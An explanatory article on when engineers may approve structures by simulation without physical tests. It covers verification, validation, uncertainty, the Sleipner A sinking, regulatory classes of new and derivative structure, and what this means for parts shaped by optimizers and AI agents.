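# When Engineers Trust Simulation Alone, and What This Means for AI-Designed Artifacts

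## What it means to rely on simulation alone

Engineers in many industries approve physical objects based on a computer simulation, without first loading, crashing or flying the finished object. The aircraft industry uses names such as virtual certification and certification by analysis for this practice. The idea of replacing tests with calculation predates simulation software. US aviation rules have allowed it for some strength tests, under certain conditions, since the early 1940s, according to *Proof of Structure* (2014), a guidance circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

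Suppose a manufacturer raises the permitted weight of an existing airliner. This increases the load on a bracket inside the wing, so the engineers thicken the metal and fit larger bolts, but keep the same alloy, general shape and spacing of the surrounding structure. They broke the old bracket in a test rig years ago, and their computer model predicted the result well. The same model now shows that the new bracket is strong enough. The FAA gives nearly this example for airframe structure in general, and says the old tests may be enough to approve the new design without testing it, provided that the changes are relatively minor and the engineers understand their effects well.

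Suppose instead that an optimizer proposes the new bracket, with a branching, bone-like shape that nobody has ever built. The engineers run the same software and get the same predicted strength. The FAA would probably class this bracket as "new structure", for which it typically expects new strength tests. The software is equally good in both cases, but engineers have far less experience to support its prediction for the new shape. How much support does a simulated result need before engineers can do without the test? What could provide that support when an AI system designed the shape?

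### Models, solvers and meshes

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines a model as "a description or representation of a system, entity, phenomenon, or process". The bracket's model consists of equations for how metal deforms, plus the bracket's shape, its material properties, the loads on it and the way the wing holds it. These equations can be solved exactly only for simple shapes, so for other shapes engineers mostly use the finite element method. They divide the shape into a finite element mesh, made up of many small regions (elements) that meet at shared points (nodes). A simple formula describes how the metal moves inside each element, which leaves only the movements of the nodes unknown. There are a finite number of these, so a computer can solve for them.

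The solver is the program that computes them. In the simplest case, where deflections are small and the metal springs back when the load comes off, it solves

K u = f

where f lists the forces on the nodes, u lists their unknown displacements, and K, the stiffness matrix, encodes the bracket's shape and material. From the displacements the software works out the strain (how far the metal stretches locally) and from the strain the stress. If the metal yields, bends a long way or presses against another part, K is no longer constant and the problem becomes non-linear, which makes it slower to solve and easier to get wrong.

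Engineers then compare the result with what the part has to withstand. NASA (2022), in its strength standard for spaceflight hardware, uses this measure of margin:

margin of safety = allowable load / (limit load × factor of safety) − 1

The limit load is the highest load that engineers expect in service. The factor of safety is a fixed multiplier that covers what the analysis does not capture. If the limit load is 20 kilonewtons and the factor is 1.25, the bracket must carry 25 kilonewtons. If the simulation predicts that it can carry 30, the margin is 30/25 − 1, or 0.2, and the bracket passes because the margin is above zero. Any error in the predicted 30 kilonewtons also makes the margin wrong.

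### Verification, validation and calibration

The prediction can fail in two separate ways. The software may solve its equations badly, because of a programming mistake, say, or a mesh too coarse to pick up a sharp peak of stress. Checking for this is verification. Or the software may solve the equations perfectly and the equations may describe the bracket badly. Validation is the measurement of how well the model's predictions match the real world, and NASA and European regulators both define it relative to the model's intended use. That qualification does a lot of work. A model that predicts to within a few percent how far the bracket bends may be worthless for predicting when it cracks, so it makes little sense to call a model "validated" without saying for what. (Space engineers also use "verification" more broadly, for any showing by test or analysis that hardware meets its requirements.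 In the simulation literature the word has the narrower meaning.)

Calibration is easy to mistake for validation. Nobody knows exactly how stiff a bolted joint is, so an analyst may adjust the joint's stiffness in the model until the computed deflection matches the measured one. This is legitimate and often necessary, but the match shows only that the analyst found a stiffness that works for that test. *Modelling & Simulation* (2020), a non-binding draft from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), warns against adjusting parameters blindly, since a model tuned to one set of tests can be invalid under other conditions. Evidence of the model's predictive power has to come from measurements not used to tune it.

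Even a well-validated model leaves uncertainty, which NASA's simulation standard divides into two kinds. Aleatory uncertainty is natural variation that further study cannot reduce, such as the difference in breaking load between two brackets from the same batch of alloy. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, such as not knowing how much friction acts in a joint, or not knowing that the bracket can buckle in a way the model leaves out. Engineers can explore natural variation on a computer by running the model thousands of times with slightly different strengths and loads. These runs cannot reveal a kind of buckling that is missing from the equations, but a physical test might, even on the first attempt.

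Under the European Cooperation for Space Standardization's rules (ECSS, 2019), space engineers multiply loads by a "model factor" to cover uncertainty in their mathematical models. The factor is typically 1.2 at the start of a new satellite's development, and engineers may reduce it to 1.0 as tests show that the models agree with measurements.

### The tests behind an untested part

Relying on "simulation alone" nearly always means that nobody tests the particular object in question. The simulation method still rests on tests of materials, joints and similar objects, and engineers in regulated fields almost never make a decision without any physical evidence. EASA calls the term "certification by analysis" "somewhat inaccurate" because it suggests that testing has become unnecessary, which is true only for a properly verified and validated analysis used within the limits of its validity.

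Aircraft engineers picture the earlier tests as a pyramid. At the bottom are many cheap tests of coupons, small strips of material pulled until they break. Above these are tests of structural elements and details such as joints, then of larger assemblies, and at the top perhaps a single complete airframe. Engineers compare prediction with measurement at each level before they trust the model at the next. For the thickened bracket, they know the alloy's strength from coupon tests and the joint's behavior from joint tests, and their confidence in the model as a whole comes from the old bracket. Earlier tests can also support calculations of air loads. For an aircraft close in size and configuration to an approved one, EASA's *CS 25.301 Loads* can allow engineers to set the flight loads without new flight measurements, using calculations that they have validated in a wind tunnel and can support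 with earlier flight-test experience.

NASA's strength standard allows a "no-test" decision only for metallic structures, and a project must write its own criteria and get them approved by the agency's technical authority. NASA gives three examples of acceptable grounds. The first is that the structure closely resembles an earlier one that passed its tests, and those tests agreed well with the predictions. The second is that engineers have tested the critical, hard-to-analyze pieces separately and shown that the model matches the results. The third is that the structure is simple enough to be statically determinate and engineers have high confidence in the loads. In a statically determinate structure, the force in every member follows from the balance of forces alone, whatever the stiffness of the parts, so the model has little room to be wrong. The branching bracket has many load paths,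 and no similar structure has been tested, so it would struggle to meet any of the three.

NASA rates how much a model influences a decision on a five-step scale. The top step, "controlling", covers decisions that rest on a model alone, with no data from the real system or a similar one and no second model for comparison.

### Three degrees of reliance

It helps to separate three arrangements that people tend to run together.

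*Full reliance* means that engineers approve an object without testing it, based on the simulation and whatever earlier tests support the method. The thickened bracket is an example. Regulators often require such objects to be stronger. For metal satellite parts, ECSS sets the factor of safety against breaking at 1.25, or at 2.0 when engineers show the strength by analysis only. With a factor of 2.0, the margin in the earlier example becomes 30/40 − 1, or −0.25, so the bracket that passed now fails. It would have to be a third stronger to pass untested. NASA states that raising the factors does not by itself justify skipping the test. This seems right, because a factor of two covers only errors smaller than a factor of two, and nobody knows how large the error is for an unfamiliar design.

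*Analysis supported by test* means that engineers test the object, or large pieces of it, under some conditions and use the model for the others. This is the usual route for new airframe structure. Engineers load the structure to its limit load and compare the measured deflections and internal loads with the predicted ones. They then take only selected cases up to ultimate load, which is the limit load times the factor of safety, because ultimate tests often leave the specimen permanently bent. For the load cases they didn't apply, engineers rely on the model, and they trust it because of the tests on the same object.

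*Simulation used to choose tests* involves the least reliance on the model. An aircraft seat comes in many versions, with different leg spacings and fittings, and crash-testing each one would be slow and expensive. The FAA's *Methodology for Dynamic Seat Certification by Analysis* (2018) permits using simulation to find the most critical version, which is then crash-tested on a sled, so the approval rests on a physical result. The approval still depends on the model in a less visible way, because if the model identifies the wrong version, the seat can pass its test while the real worst case goes unexamined. EASA addresses this by using the test results to check the model.

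These arrangements differ in how engineers use the model to make the decision, and they can use the same software in more than one way. A seat maker may use a model to choose the test and then, once the baseline seat has passed, use it in place of a test for a modified version. Evidence that was good enough to justify using the model to choose a test may not be good enough to justify using it to replace one.

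### Why engineers do not test everything

Tests catch what models miss, but engineers don't test every object under every condition, partly because of the cost. An aircraft structure has many critical load conditions, and covering them by test alone would take more specimens than anyone can afford to build and break. The FAA calls the test-only route impractical in most cases. Flight testing is also slow. Manufacturers typically need 12 to 18 months to fly all the maneuvers that certification requires, the Stanford aerospace professor Juan Alonso told Keith Button for an article in *Aerospace America* around 2022.

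Tests can also kill people. In April 2011 a Gulfstream G650 business jet took off from Roswell, New Mexico, with one engine deliberately throttled back to idle to show how slowly the aircraft could safely climb away. A wing stalled a few feet off the ground and all four people aboard died. US accident investigators concluded that Gulfstream had not checked its target speeds by simulation, which could have shown that they were unachievable. The accident shows that engineers should simulate before a dangerous test, but it is weaker evidence that they should simulate instead of testing, partly because Alonso still found the standard models inaccurate for airflow near the stall more than a decade later.

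Engineers cannot sensibly test some conditions in the real world. Boeing's Rob Gregg pointed Button to combinations such as multiple engine failures, which a test pilot could hardly fly. A model can cover thousands of such combinations, so EASA accepts that more simulation can make a product safer. It also warns that modern software is "deceivingly simple to use" and that inexperienced users can easily get wrong results.

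A test also samples only one specimen, which may be stronger than the parts that go into service. To account for this, the FAA requires higher test loads when a manufacturer relies on tests alone for a part that carries flight loads with no alternative load path. For metals, it accepts a 15 percent increase in place of a detailed analysis.

One-off objects are the hardest case because engineers can't break the only copy to find out how strong it is. For spacecraft and science payloads, NASA allows a "protoflight" test, in which engineers load the flight hardware itself beyond its limit load but below the point at which it would yield. The test catches bad workmanship and shows some margin, but it doesn't measure the margin against failure, which engineers still have to calculate.

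### How a design can come from AI

An AI-designed artifact is a physical object whose shape, material or layout came mainly from an optimizer, a machine-learned model or an AI agent. The oldest common method, topology optimization, involves no learning. The engineer specifies a block of space, the loads and the supports, a solver computes how much each element contributes to carrying the load, and an algorithm moves material away from regions that carry little load until a skeleton-like structure remains. Engineers can also run the solver on a limited set of designs, fit a fast approximation called a surrogate model to the results, and let an optimizer search that model for promising designs. A generative model learns from existing designs and produces new geometry directly, without necessarily accounting for physics. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback*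 (2026) identifies this gap in current benchmarks for computer-aided design, which rarely check whether anyone could build and use the result. An agent built on a language model can also operate the design software and the solver, reading each result and revising the shape. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) had such an agent redesign a stent, a mesh tube that holds an artery open, using about 1,650 adjustable values.

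That agent used at most fifteen simulations of about two hours each, and its language-model calls cost 19 dollars. At such prices, a company can generate new shapes much faster than any laboratory can build them and test them to failure. Each new shape has a predicted performance but no test history, so any physical evidence for it has to come from older objects, which may not resemble it closely.

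## Checking the solver and comparing the model with experiment

Engineers check the software first, then the mesh, and only then whether the equations describe the real object. If a prediction disagrees with a test and nobody has checked the software, the cause could be the software, the mesh or the equations. A prediction can also agree with a test only because a bug cancels the effect of a bad physical assumption.

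### Code verification

Buggy solvers often produce plausible output. *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation* (Roy, 2004) ranks four ways to catch the bugs. The weakest is to ask an expert whether the results look right. The second is to measure the error against a known exact solution, and the third is to check that the error shrinks as the mesh gets finer. The most demanding is to check that the error shrinks as fast as theory predicts.

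For most numerical methods the error is roughly proportional to h^p, where h is the size of the elements and p is the order of accuracy. Halving the elements of a second-order method should cut the error to a quarter. Mathematicians derive this formal order from the method itself. An analyst obtains the observed order by running the code on two meshes:

p = ln(error on coarse mesh / error on fine mesh) / ln r

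where r is the ratio of the element sizes. If the observed order falls short of the formal one, the code may contain a mistake.

An analyst needs the exact answer to measure a code's error. Exact answers exist mostly for simple problems, which leave parts of the code untested. Roy gives the example of a fluid between two plates, one of which slides. The velocity varies linearly across the gap, so the viscous diffusion term, a second derivative, is zero everywhere. A code could therefore have an error in that term and still match the exact answer.

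The method of manufactured solutions checks a solver by working backwards. The analyst picks an answer, puts it into the equations and works out what load would produce it. The solver then receives that load and should return the chosen answer. The answer need not be physically realistic, because the method checks only the mathematics.

Take a bar with both ends fixed and a force spread along its length. In convenient units, the displacement u satisfies −u″ = b, where b is the force at each point. Suppose the analyst picks u = sin(πx) for a bar running from x = 0 to x = 1. Differentiating twice gives b = π² sin(πx). The exact displacement at the middle is 1, and a standard second-order scheme gives these errors there:

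| Pieces in the bar | Error, correct code | Error, code that makes the force 1 percent too large |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.053 | 0.064 |
| 8 | 0.013 | 0.023 |
| 16 | 0.003 | 0.013 |

The correct code's error falls by a factor of about four each time the mesh is refined, so the observed order is 2. On four pieces the faulty code looks almost as good, and an expert glancing at the result would probably miss the bug. But its observed order drops to 1.5 and then 0.8, and its error levels off at 0.01 on finer meshes.

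Roy describes the same procedure for two airflow codes, using manufactured patterns of density, velocity and pressure on five meshes, from 9 × 9 to 129 × 129 points. Both codes showed second-order accuracy. The meshes were regular squares, and Roy notes that stretched and skewed meshes would give a more general check. *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (Salari and Knupp, 2000) reports blind trials at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons laboratory. The trials showed that the method can expose any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. The method generally misses mistakes that only make a code slow or prone to crash. It also needs smooth solutions, so shock waves and boundaries between materials were still a research problem when Roy wrote.

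Most engineers buy their solver and can't easily insert artificial loads into its equations. EASA therefore expects the software developer to verify the code and keep evidence to show the manufacturer or the agency on request. The agency does not approve software. A company that writes its own solver, or even a script that supports a commercial one, has to verify that code itself.

### Solution verification

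Analysts need to verify the code once per version of the software, but they need to check every significantly different calculation, because a correct solver still gives a poor answer on a poor mesh. They can usually make round-off error very small by carrying more digits, and iterative error very small by running the solver longer. The remaining numerical error is discretization error, which comes from dividing a continuous object into finite pieces.

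Nobody knows the exact answer for a real bracket, so analysts estimate the error by running the same problem on three meshes. Call the results f₁ on the finest mesh, f₂ on the middle one and f₃ on the coarsest, with elements growing by a factor r each time. If the error behaves as theory predicts, then

f₁ = f + g h^p,  f₂ = f + g (rh)^p,  f₃ = f + g (r²h)^p

where f is the exact solution of the equations and g is an unknown constant. Subtracting neighboring results removes f, and dividing the differences removes g and h:

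p = ln[(f₃ − f₂) / (f₂ − f₁)] / ln r

With p known, the first two equations give an estimate of the exact solution:

f ≈ f₁ + (f₁ − f₂) / (r^p − 1)

This is Richardson extrapolation. According to Roy, Richardson first used it to calculate the stresses in a masonry dam, with all the arithmetic done by hand.

Suppose the peak stress in a part comes out as 120, then 104, then 100 megapascals as the elements halve in size. The differences are 16 and 4, so p = ln 4 / ln 2 = 2. The extrapolated stress is 100 − 4/3, or 98.7 megapascals. To turn this into an error band, analysts use the grid convergence index (GCI), which Patrick Roache proposed in *Perspective* (1994) as a uniform way to report such studies:

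GCI = Fs · |(f₂ − f₁) / f₁| / (r^p − 1)

Fs is a factor of safety on the error estimate. With Fs = 1.25, the GCI is 1.25 × 0.04 / 3, or 1.7 percent, so the analyst would report 100 megapascals with a numerical uncertainty of ±1.7 percent. Roy explains that without the factor, the uncertainty band would contain the exact solution only about half the time. Roache recommends 1.25 when the analyst has used three meshes to confirm the expected order, and 3 when the analyst has only two meshes and must assume the order. In 2004, the factor needed for 95 percent confidence was still in dispute.

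Many analysts report only how much the answer changed between the last two meshes, which can be badly misleading. In Roy's example, a 5 percent change means an error of about 0.7 percent for a third-order method with elements halved, but about 9 percent for a first-order method with elements shrunk by a third. An analyst could also make the change tiny by barely refining the mesh.

Real calculations are less tidy than the example of 120, 104 and 100. *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, an NPARC Alliance tutorial on a NASA website, calculates the air pressure recovered in a supersonic engine inlet and gets 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050 on successive meshes. The observed order is 1.79, compared with a theoretical order of 2, and the GCI is 0.1 percent. The tutorial attributes the lower order to features such as shocks and uneven meshes, then checks that the errors shrink at a consistent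 rate from one mesh to the next.

That check matters because Richardson extrapolation is accurate only when the meshes are already fine enough (Phillips and Roy, 2014). On meshes that are far too coarse, no choice of Fs is sure to be safe. The method also fails at a perfectly sharp inside corner, where the equations of elasticity give infinite stress. Each finer mesh gives a higher stress there, and there is no finite value to extrapolate to.

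### The loss of Sleipner A

On August 23, 1991, workers were lowering the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform into a fjord near Stavanger, Norway, to prepare it for its deck. At 5:49 a.m. they heard a loud bang from inside. Water came in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank about 18 minutes later, as Lindberg recounts in *Sleipner A GBS*. All 22 people aboard escaped unhurt. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000) put the total loss at about $700 million in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*. The design firm had hired two of them to study the failure.

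The base was a cluster of 24 hollow cells. Where the cells met, their walls enclosed small triangular shafts called tricells, which were open at the top and filled with seawater. The water pressed on the tricell walls from inside, and the pressure rose as the base went deeper. The designers couldn't simply thicken the walls, because too much weight would keep the base from floating.

Their finite element model of the whole base underestimated the shear force at the ends of the tricell walls, the force that tends to slide one slice of wall past the next. *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), published by the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, puts the underestimate at about 45 percent. A web page that quotes the investigation report by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, gives 47 percent for the shear stress. The real force was therefore nearly twice the computed one.

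NAFEMS traces the error to the mesh and to how the engineers calculated forces from its results. To fit the whole base into the computers of the time, they used large elements, some of them skewed. When NAFEMS repeated the calculation with similarly skewed elements, the shear was off by 48 percent even at the section through the middle of the element, where rectangular elements give the correct average. *The Loss of the Sleipner A Platform* (Barry, 2013), a student paper, adds that the engineers used a parabola to extend the stresses to the edge of the wall, although shear varies linearly along such a wall.

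A mesh study might have caught this, but only if the engineers had looked at the right quantity. In the NAFEMS calculations, one common way of adding up stresses across the wall gave shear values that differed by about 20 percent between the two sides of the section, even on the finest mesh. Adding up the forces at the nodes gave the correct shear on every mesh. A hand calculation would also have given the correct shear, because by symmetry each end of the wall carries half the water load, whatever the stiffness of the rest of the structure.

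The engineers also overestimated how much shear the wall could take. The base had to withstand 70 meters of water with a factor of safety of 1.5, so the wall had to hold up to 105 meters. Its strength was 120 meters according to the design formulas in the Norwegian concrete code, but it failed at about 65. SINTEF also attributed the failure to poorly anchored reinforcement. Collins and colleagues calculated that steel bars half a meter longer would have let the wall withstand about 20 meters more water, enough to survive the operation but still short of the required 105.

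The software checked several thousand locations under several hundred load cases and selected the critical ones for engineers to examine by hand. Both errors made the tricell walls look safe, so the software never selected them. Formal quality assurance also missed the problem. According to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018), the builder later confirmed the cause by testing eight full-scale sections. Engineers designed the replacement base by hand because fixing the computer routines would have taken too long.

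### Comparing the model with a test

Once engineers know the numerical error, they can ask how well the equations describe the world. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers set out a method in its *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), known as V&V 20. It starts from the comparison error:

E = S − D

where S is the simulated value and D is the measured one. Coleman, in *An Overview of ASME V&V 20*, explains why E is not simply the model's error. The measurement D has an error of its own. So does S, because of the mesh and because nobody knows the inputs, such as material stiffness, exactly. Writing δ for each error,

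E = δ_model + (δ_num + δ_input − δ_D)

Engineers want δ_model, the part that comes from wrong or missing physics. They can't know the errors in the brackets, but they can estimate how large these are likely to be. If the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

and δ_model probably lies between E − u_val and E + u_val. The term u_num comes from solution verification, often from the GCI.

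Suppose the simulation predicts 103, the test gives 100, and the three uncertainties are 1, 2 and 2. Then E = 3 and u_val = √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. The difference is no larger than the uncertainty, so the test has not detected any model error, but there may still be some. The range E ± u_val runs from 0 to 6. If the errors follow a bell curve, the 95 percent range is about twice as wide, from −3 to 9, so the model could overpredict strength by as much as 9 percent. If the simulation had predicted 120, E would have been 20, far above u_val, and nearly all of the difference would have to be model error.

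An imprecise measurement makes it easier for a model to agree with experiment. If the measurement uncertainty rose from 2 to 10, u_val would rise to about 10, and the same difference of 3 would fall even further within it, although the engineers would know less. In an example from ASME's *VVUQ Intro Module* (2026), a model predicts that a projectile will fly 86.6 meters, and the measured range is 80.3. The model's uncertainty is 6.5 meters and the measurement's is 2.0, which combine to 6.8 under the V&V 20 formula. The difference of 6.3 meters is smaller than this combined uncertainty, so the comparison cannot rule out that the model's physics is right.

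The result also applies only to the quantity measured and the conditions of the test. Coleman limits the standard's scope to the "validation point". *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard* (Eça, Dowding and Roache, 2022) adds that the procedure measures model error, not whether that error is acceptable. A 9 percent error might be harmless in a part with a large margin but make one with a 5 percent margin fail.

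Aircraft engineers usually work with simpler rules. EASA regards computed deformations within 5 percent of the test, and stresses and strains within 10 percent, as commonly acceptable. It stresses that these are not hard limits, and that a worse match may be tolerable in a non-critical condition. It also observes that most applicants do not carry out a full uncertainty analysis of their test data, and asks them at least to show error bands. Even when the bands for test and analysis overlap completely, EASA warns, "both could still be wrong". (Crash engineers, who compare whole curves over time, use different scores.)

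### Why blind predictions count for more

A match with the data used for calibration is weak evidence that a model's physics is right, because a model with enough adjustable parameters can often fit those data even when its physics is wrong. ASME's *VVUQ Intro Module Part 3 Validation* (2025) defines a result as a prediction only if the measured data it is compared with played no part in developing the model.

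Analysts can also fit a model to known data without meaning to. When the first run disagrees with the test, they look for mistakes, find a questionable assumption and change it, but they stop looking if the run agrees. EASA therefore wants analysts to finish their calculations before they see the validation results.

The study of Sleipner by Collins and colleagues shows how hard such evidence can be to judge. Their first computer run predicted that the wall would fail at 62 meters of water, and it actually failed at 65. They had developed their model of concrete from separate laboratory experiments, so the result was more than curve fitting. But they already knew which wall had failed and at what depth, which can shape many small choices in a model. The same prediction would have been much stronger evidence if they had made it before the base sank.

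Sandia set up its Fracture Challenges to obtain blind predictions of how metal tears. The organizers give volunteer teams the shape of a specimen and test data on its material. The teams submit their predictions while laboratories break the real specimens and keep the results secret. For the first challenge, in 2012, thirteen teams predicted how a crack would start and grow in a steel specimen with a simple but unfamiliar shape. Their methods ranged from short engineering calculations to elaborate multiscale simulations. *The Sandia Fracture Challenge* (Boyce, Kramer and colleagues, 2014) reported that the answers varied widely, with "a striking lack of consistency" between research groups.

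The second challenge used a titanium alloy sheet with an unusual pattern of notches and holes, so that it could fail by pulling apart or by shearing. Fourteen teams predicted the crack path, the peak force and the displacement at which the crack would start, for slow loading and for loading that broke the sheet in about a tenth of a second. Three laboratories ran the tests. Boyce and colleagues (2016) found that teams had represented the grips of the test machine inconsistently, and that models of fast loading needed to include the heat the metal generates as it deforms. Analysts choose how to model the grips and whether to include heat, so verifying the solver would not have exposed these problems.

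The third challenge most resembles the branching bracket. Twenty-one teams had to predict the failure of a 3D-printed steel bar with holes and internal cavities that conventional machining could not have produced. Kramer and colleagues (2019) gave them tensile tests of samples printed on the same plate and X-ray scans of the actual bars, which is far more than most companies have for a new shape. The printed bars behaved fairly consistently, and all failed in the same way. The organizers attributed this to the holes, which concentrated the stress so strongly that small flaws in the printed metal mattered little. That is encouraging for printed parts, but it may not apply to a smooth, optimized shape that spreads stress evenly, because small flaws matter more there.

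### Where airflow predictions hold up

The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) has run workshops since 2001 in which many teams compute the airflow around the same aircraft. The teams mostly use Reynolds-averaged methods, which replace the rapid swirling of turbulence with a model of its average effect. The workshops are not always blind tests, because the wind-tunnel data are often public beforehand, but they show how much results vary between teams.

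The sixth drag prediction workshop, in 2016, used NASA's Common Research Model, a generic airliner shape. Its standard meshes ranged from about 7 million to 208 million cells. Tinoco and colleagues (2018) reported that, near cruise conditions, results varied less between teams than at earlier workshops, and predictions of the extra drag from adding engines were very good. But as the wing tilted up toward buffet (the shaking that begins when air starts to separate from the wing), many solutions showed the flow separating too early, and the rest varied widely in lift and pitching moment.

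Predictions are harder still for an aircraft flying slowly with its flaps and slats out. At the fourth high-lift prediction workshop, in January 2022, teams simulated a landing version of the same airliner. Rumsey, Slotnick and Woeber (2023) found that Reynolds-averaged methods were unreliable near maximum lift, just before the wing stalls. Methods that compute the larger turbulent eddies directly came closer to the measurements but required much more computation.

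The fracture challenges showed a similar pattern. Simulation is most dependable when behavior is smooth and familiar, as when air flows cleanly over a wing or metal springs back after loading, and least dependable near a limit, where the flow separates or the metal tears. This makes it hard to justify skipping a strength test, because the safety margin depends on the load at which the part fails.

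### Can a model be validated at all?

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994) that validating a numerical model of a natural system is impossible. When groundwater flows through rock, for example, nobody can measure every crack, and outside influences never stop. Different models can also fit the same observations equally well, and concluding that a model is true because its predictions matched the data is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. In their view, successful predictions can confirm a model only partially, and models are mainly useful for exploring ideas.

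The objection succeeds if "validated" means "shown to be true". Engineers mean something weaker, that a model's accuracy has been measured for a stated use, and V&V 20 expresses that accuracy as a range of error. A model can be wrong in many details and still predict a deflection to within 5 percent. Engineers can also test their subject more directly than geologists can, for example by building ten copies of a bracket and breaking them all under controlled loads.

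This reply answers only part of the objection. Suppose an analyst makes the alloy too stiff in the model and a bolted joint too flexible. The two errors can cancel, so the computed deflection of the old bracket matches the test. In a new bracket that bends more in the metal and less at the joint, the errors would no longer cancel, and the model would underestimate the deflection. Separate tests of the alloy and the joint could have revealed the errors, but the original comparison could not, however precise the measurement.

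## When a tested model may be applied to a new design

Comparing a model with an experiment tests it only for the objects and conditions in that experiment. To use the model for a different design, engineers have to argue that the new case is close enough to the old ones. They repeat the comparison under many conditions to build a validation domain, the region in which the model's results agree acceptably with measurements. Using the model within that region is called interpolation, and using it outside is called extrapolation.

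In the handbook to its simulation standard, NASA (2026) gives the International Space Station's power supply as an example of full coverage. Engineers compared the predicted current from partly shadowed solar arrays with telemetry from orbit across the arrays' whole range of operation, but few new designs have such data.

Even when engineers interpolate, they assume that nothing important changes between the points they tested. A design can also lie outside the domain even if it falls within the tested range on each measure. If a company has tested thick brackets at high loads and thin brackets at low loads, it knows little about thin brackets at high loads.

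### Why accuracy may not carry over

Take a straight aluminum strut squeezed from both ends. A short strut fails when the stress reaches the yield strength of the metal, about 350 megapascals for a strong alloy. A long one bows sideways and collapses at a lower stress, given by Euler's buckling formula:

σ_cr = π²E / (L/r)²

Here E is the stiffness of the metal (about 70,000 megapascals), L is the strut's length, and r is a measure of its width, equal to a quarter of the diameter for a solid round strut. The ratio L/r is the slenderness. The formula assumes that the ends can rotate freely.

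When a tested model is applied to a new design, the design's distance from the tested ones matters less than whether the physical behavior changes between them. Suppose a company's model checks only for yielding, and the company has tested struts with a slenderness between 10 and 25. All of them yield long before they could buckle, so the model matches every test. For a strut with a slenderness of 80, the model predicts failure at 350 megapascals, but the strut buckles at 108. A hundred more tests on short struts would make the company more confident without revealing the mistake.

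NASA accepts that engineers sometimes have to use a model outside its validation domain, mainly in exploration and research. The quality of the model's physics and the estimate of its uncertainty then matter more. NASA also wants projects to extend the domain with further tests whenever they can.

### Inside, partly outside or wholly outside

EASA's draft memorandum CM-S-014, *Modelling & Simulation* (2020), compares the validation domain with the application domain, the designs and conditions for which a manufacturer wants to use the model.

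EASA's example of an application inside the validation domain is a newly developed aircraft whose manufacturer tests the critical load cases and uses the model for the rest. A new aircraft can fall into this category, the easiest, because the tests are done on that aircraft and create a validation domain around it.

If a manufacturer has validated its model only on metal, bird impact on a composite structure lies wholly outside the domain. EASA requires additional validation, typically from new tests, before the model can be used. The manufacturer will probably also have to change how the model represents the start and spread of damage, then repeat the verification and reassess the errors.

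EASA treats a change of theory the same way. Engineers usually predict flutter, a self-reinforcing vibration that can destroy a wing, by calculating the air loads with the doublet-lattice method. *Aeroelastic certification with EASA* (Garcia, 2026) describes this method as the certification standard. If a manufacturer switches to a more advanced airflow method, the old comparisons are no longer enough, even if the aircraft has not changed.

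EASA considers applications that fall partly outside the domain to be the most challenging. In its example, a manufacturer increases the design weight of an approved aircraft and covers the higher loads by analysis only. The model remains valid, with updates as necessary, but the manufacturer may need to run a few tests of particular features.

EASA opened this draft for comment in July 2020 and, as far as its public documents show, has not issued a final version. EASA's *Overview of planned, under development, and final Certification Memoranda*, revised on December 17, 2025, lists it as still under review after public comment. Garcia's 2026 slides list it under future developments. An industry guide, SAE's *ARP7094 Recommended Practice for Using Modeling and Simulation for Certification of Aircraft* (2025), cannot take its place because it excludes structural design and modeling.

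### New, similar and derivative structure

Established guidance already addresses much of this question for structural strength. The European rule CS 25.307 allows structural analysis only where experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure. EASA explains how to apply the rule in AMC 25.307 ("acceptable means of compliance"), which divides structures into three classes. The FAA uses the same classes in its own circular.

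*Derivative* structure is nearly identical to tested structure in its geometry, load paths, stress levels and materials, and the old tests may be enough to approve it. *Similar new* structure uses concepts comparable to those of a tested design and typically needs some additional tests. A wing with different rib spacing falls into this category if engineers have to rework the finite element model extensively. *New* structure differs significantly in concept or material and typically needs new tests to both limit and ultimate load.

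The manufacturer has to justify classifying a structure as anything other than new. It compares the structure's loads, stresses, load paths, materials and deflections with those of tested structures, and considers how far the analysis extrapolates from the stress levels reached in tests. EASA (2026) recommends the same principles for flutter.

The classes do not quite match the draft memorandum's three cases. EASA describes new, similar new and derivative structure as "basically addressing" the cases inside, partly outside and wholly outside the domain, in that order. New structure does lie inside the domain once the manufacturer has tested it, but derivative structure can hardly lie wholly outside, since it may need no new tests. Before any new testing, the reverse order makes more sense, with derivative structure inside the domain and new structure wholly outside.

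The two documents also treat a weight increase differently. AMC 25.307 counts it as derivative structure if the changes are as modest as those to the thickened wing bracket described earlier, while the draft memorandum places it partly outside the domain. Both can be right, because the answer depends on whether engineers compare loads or stresses. If the pull on a metal rod rises by 10 percent and engineers make its cross-section 10 percent larger, the load is higher than in any test, but the stress, which is load divided by area, has not changed.

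### Test triggers and accumulated changes

These classifications depend on judgment, and EASA admits that they can lead to long discussions with manufacturers. As an alternative, it suggests that manufacturers could run more tests when the predicted strain exceeds a set level, for example 80 percent of the maximum allowable strain.

A part predicted to be at this trigger would reach the allowable strain if the real strain were 25 percent higher than predicted. That leaves room for ordinary inaccuracy, but it would not protect the slender strut. At a stress of 200 megapascals, the faulty model puts the strut at 57 percent of its yield strength, well below the trigger, although the real strut would have buckled at 108 megapascals. A trigger helps only if the allowable value reflects the way the part will fail. The trigger would also apply to many optimized parts, because an optimizer that minimizes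 weight tends to remove material until much of the part is close to its limit.

Small changes can add up too. EASA asks manufacturers to investigate the cumulative effect of a series of minor changes, and warns that they may need additional validation. If a company lengthens a strut by 5 percent in each of ten successive versions, every version looks almost the same as the one before. But the tenth is 63 percent longer than the original, and its buckling stress is 62 percent lower. Comparing each version with the last design that engineers tested would show the total change, and AMC 25.307 defines derivative structure by that comparison. The comparison is especially important for optimizers, which can take thousands of small steps away from a tested starting shape.

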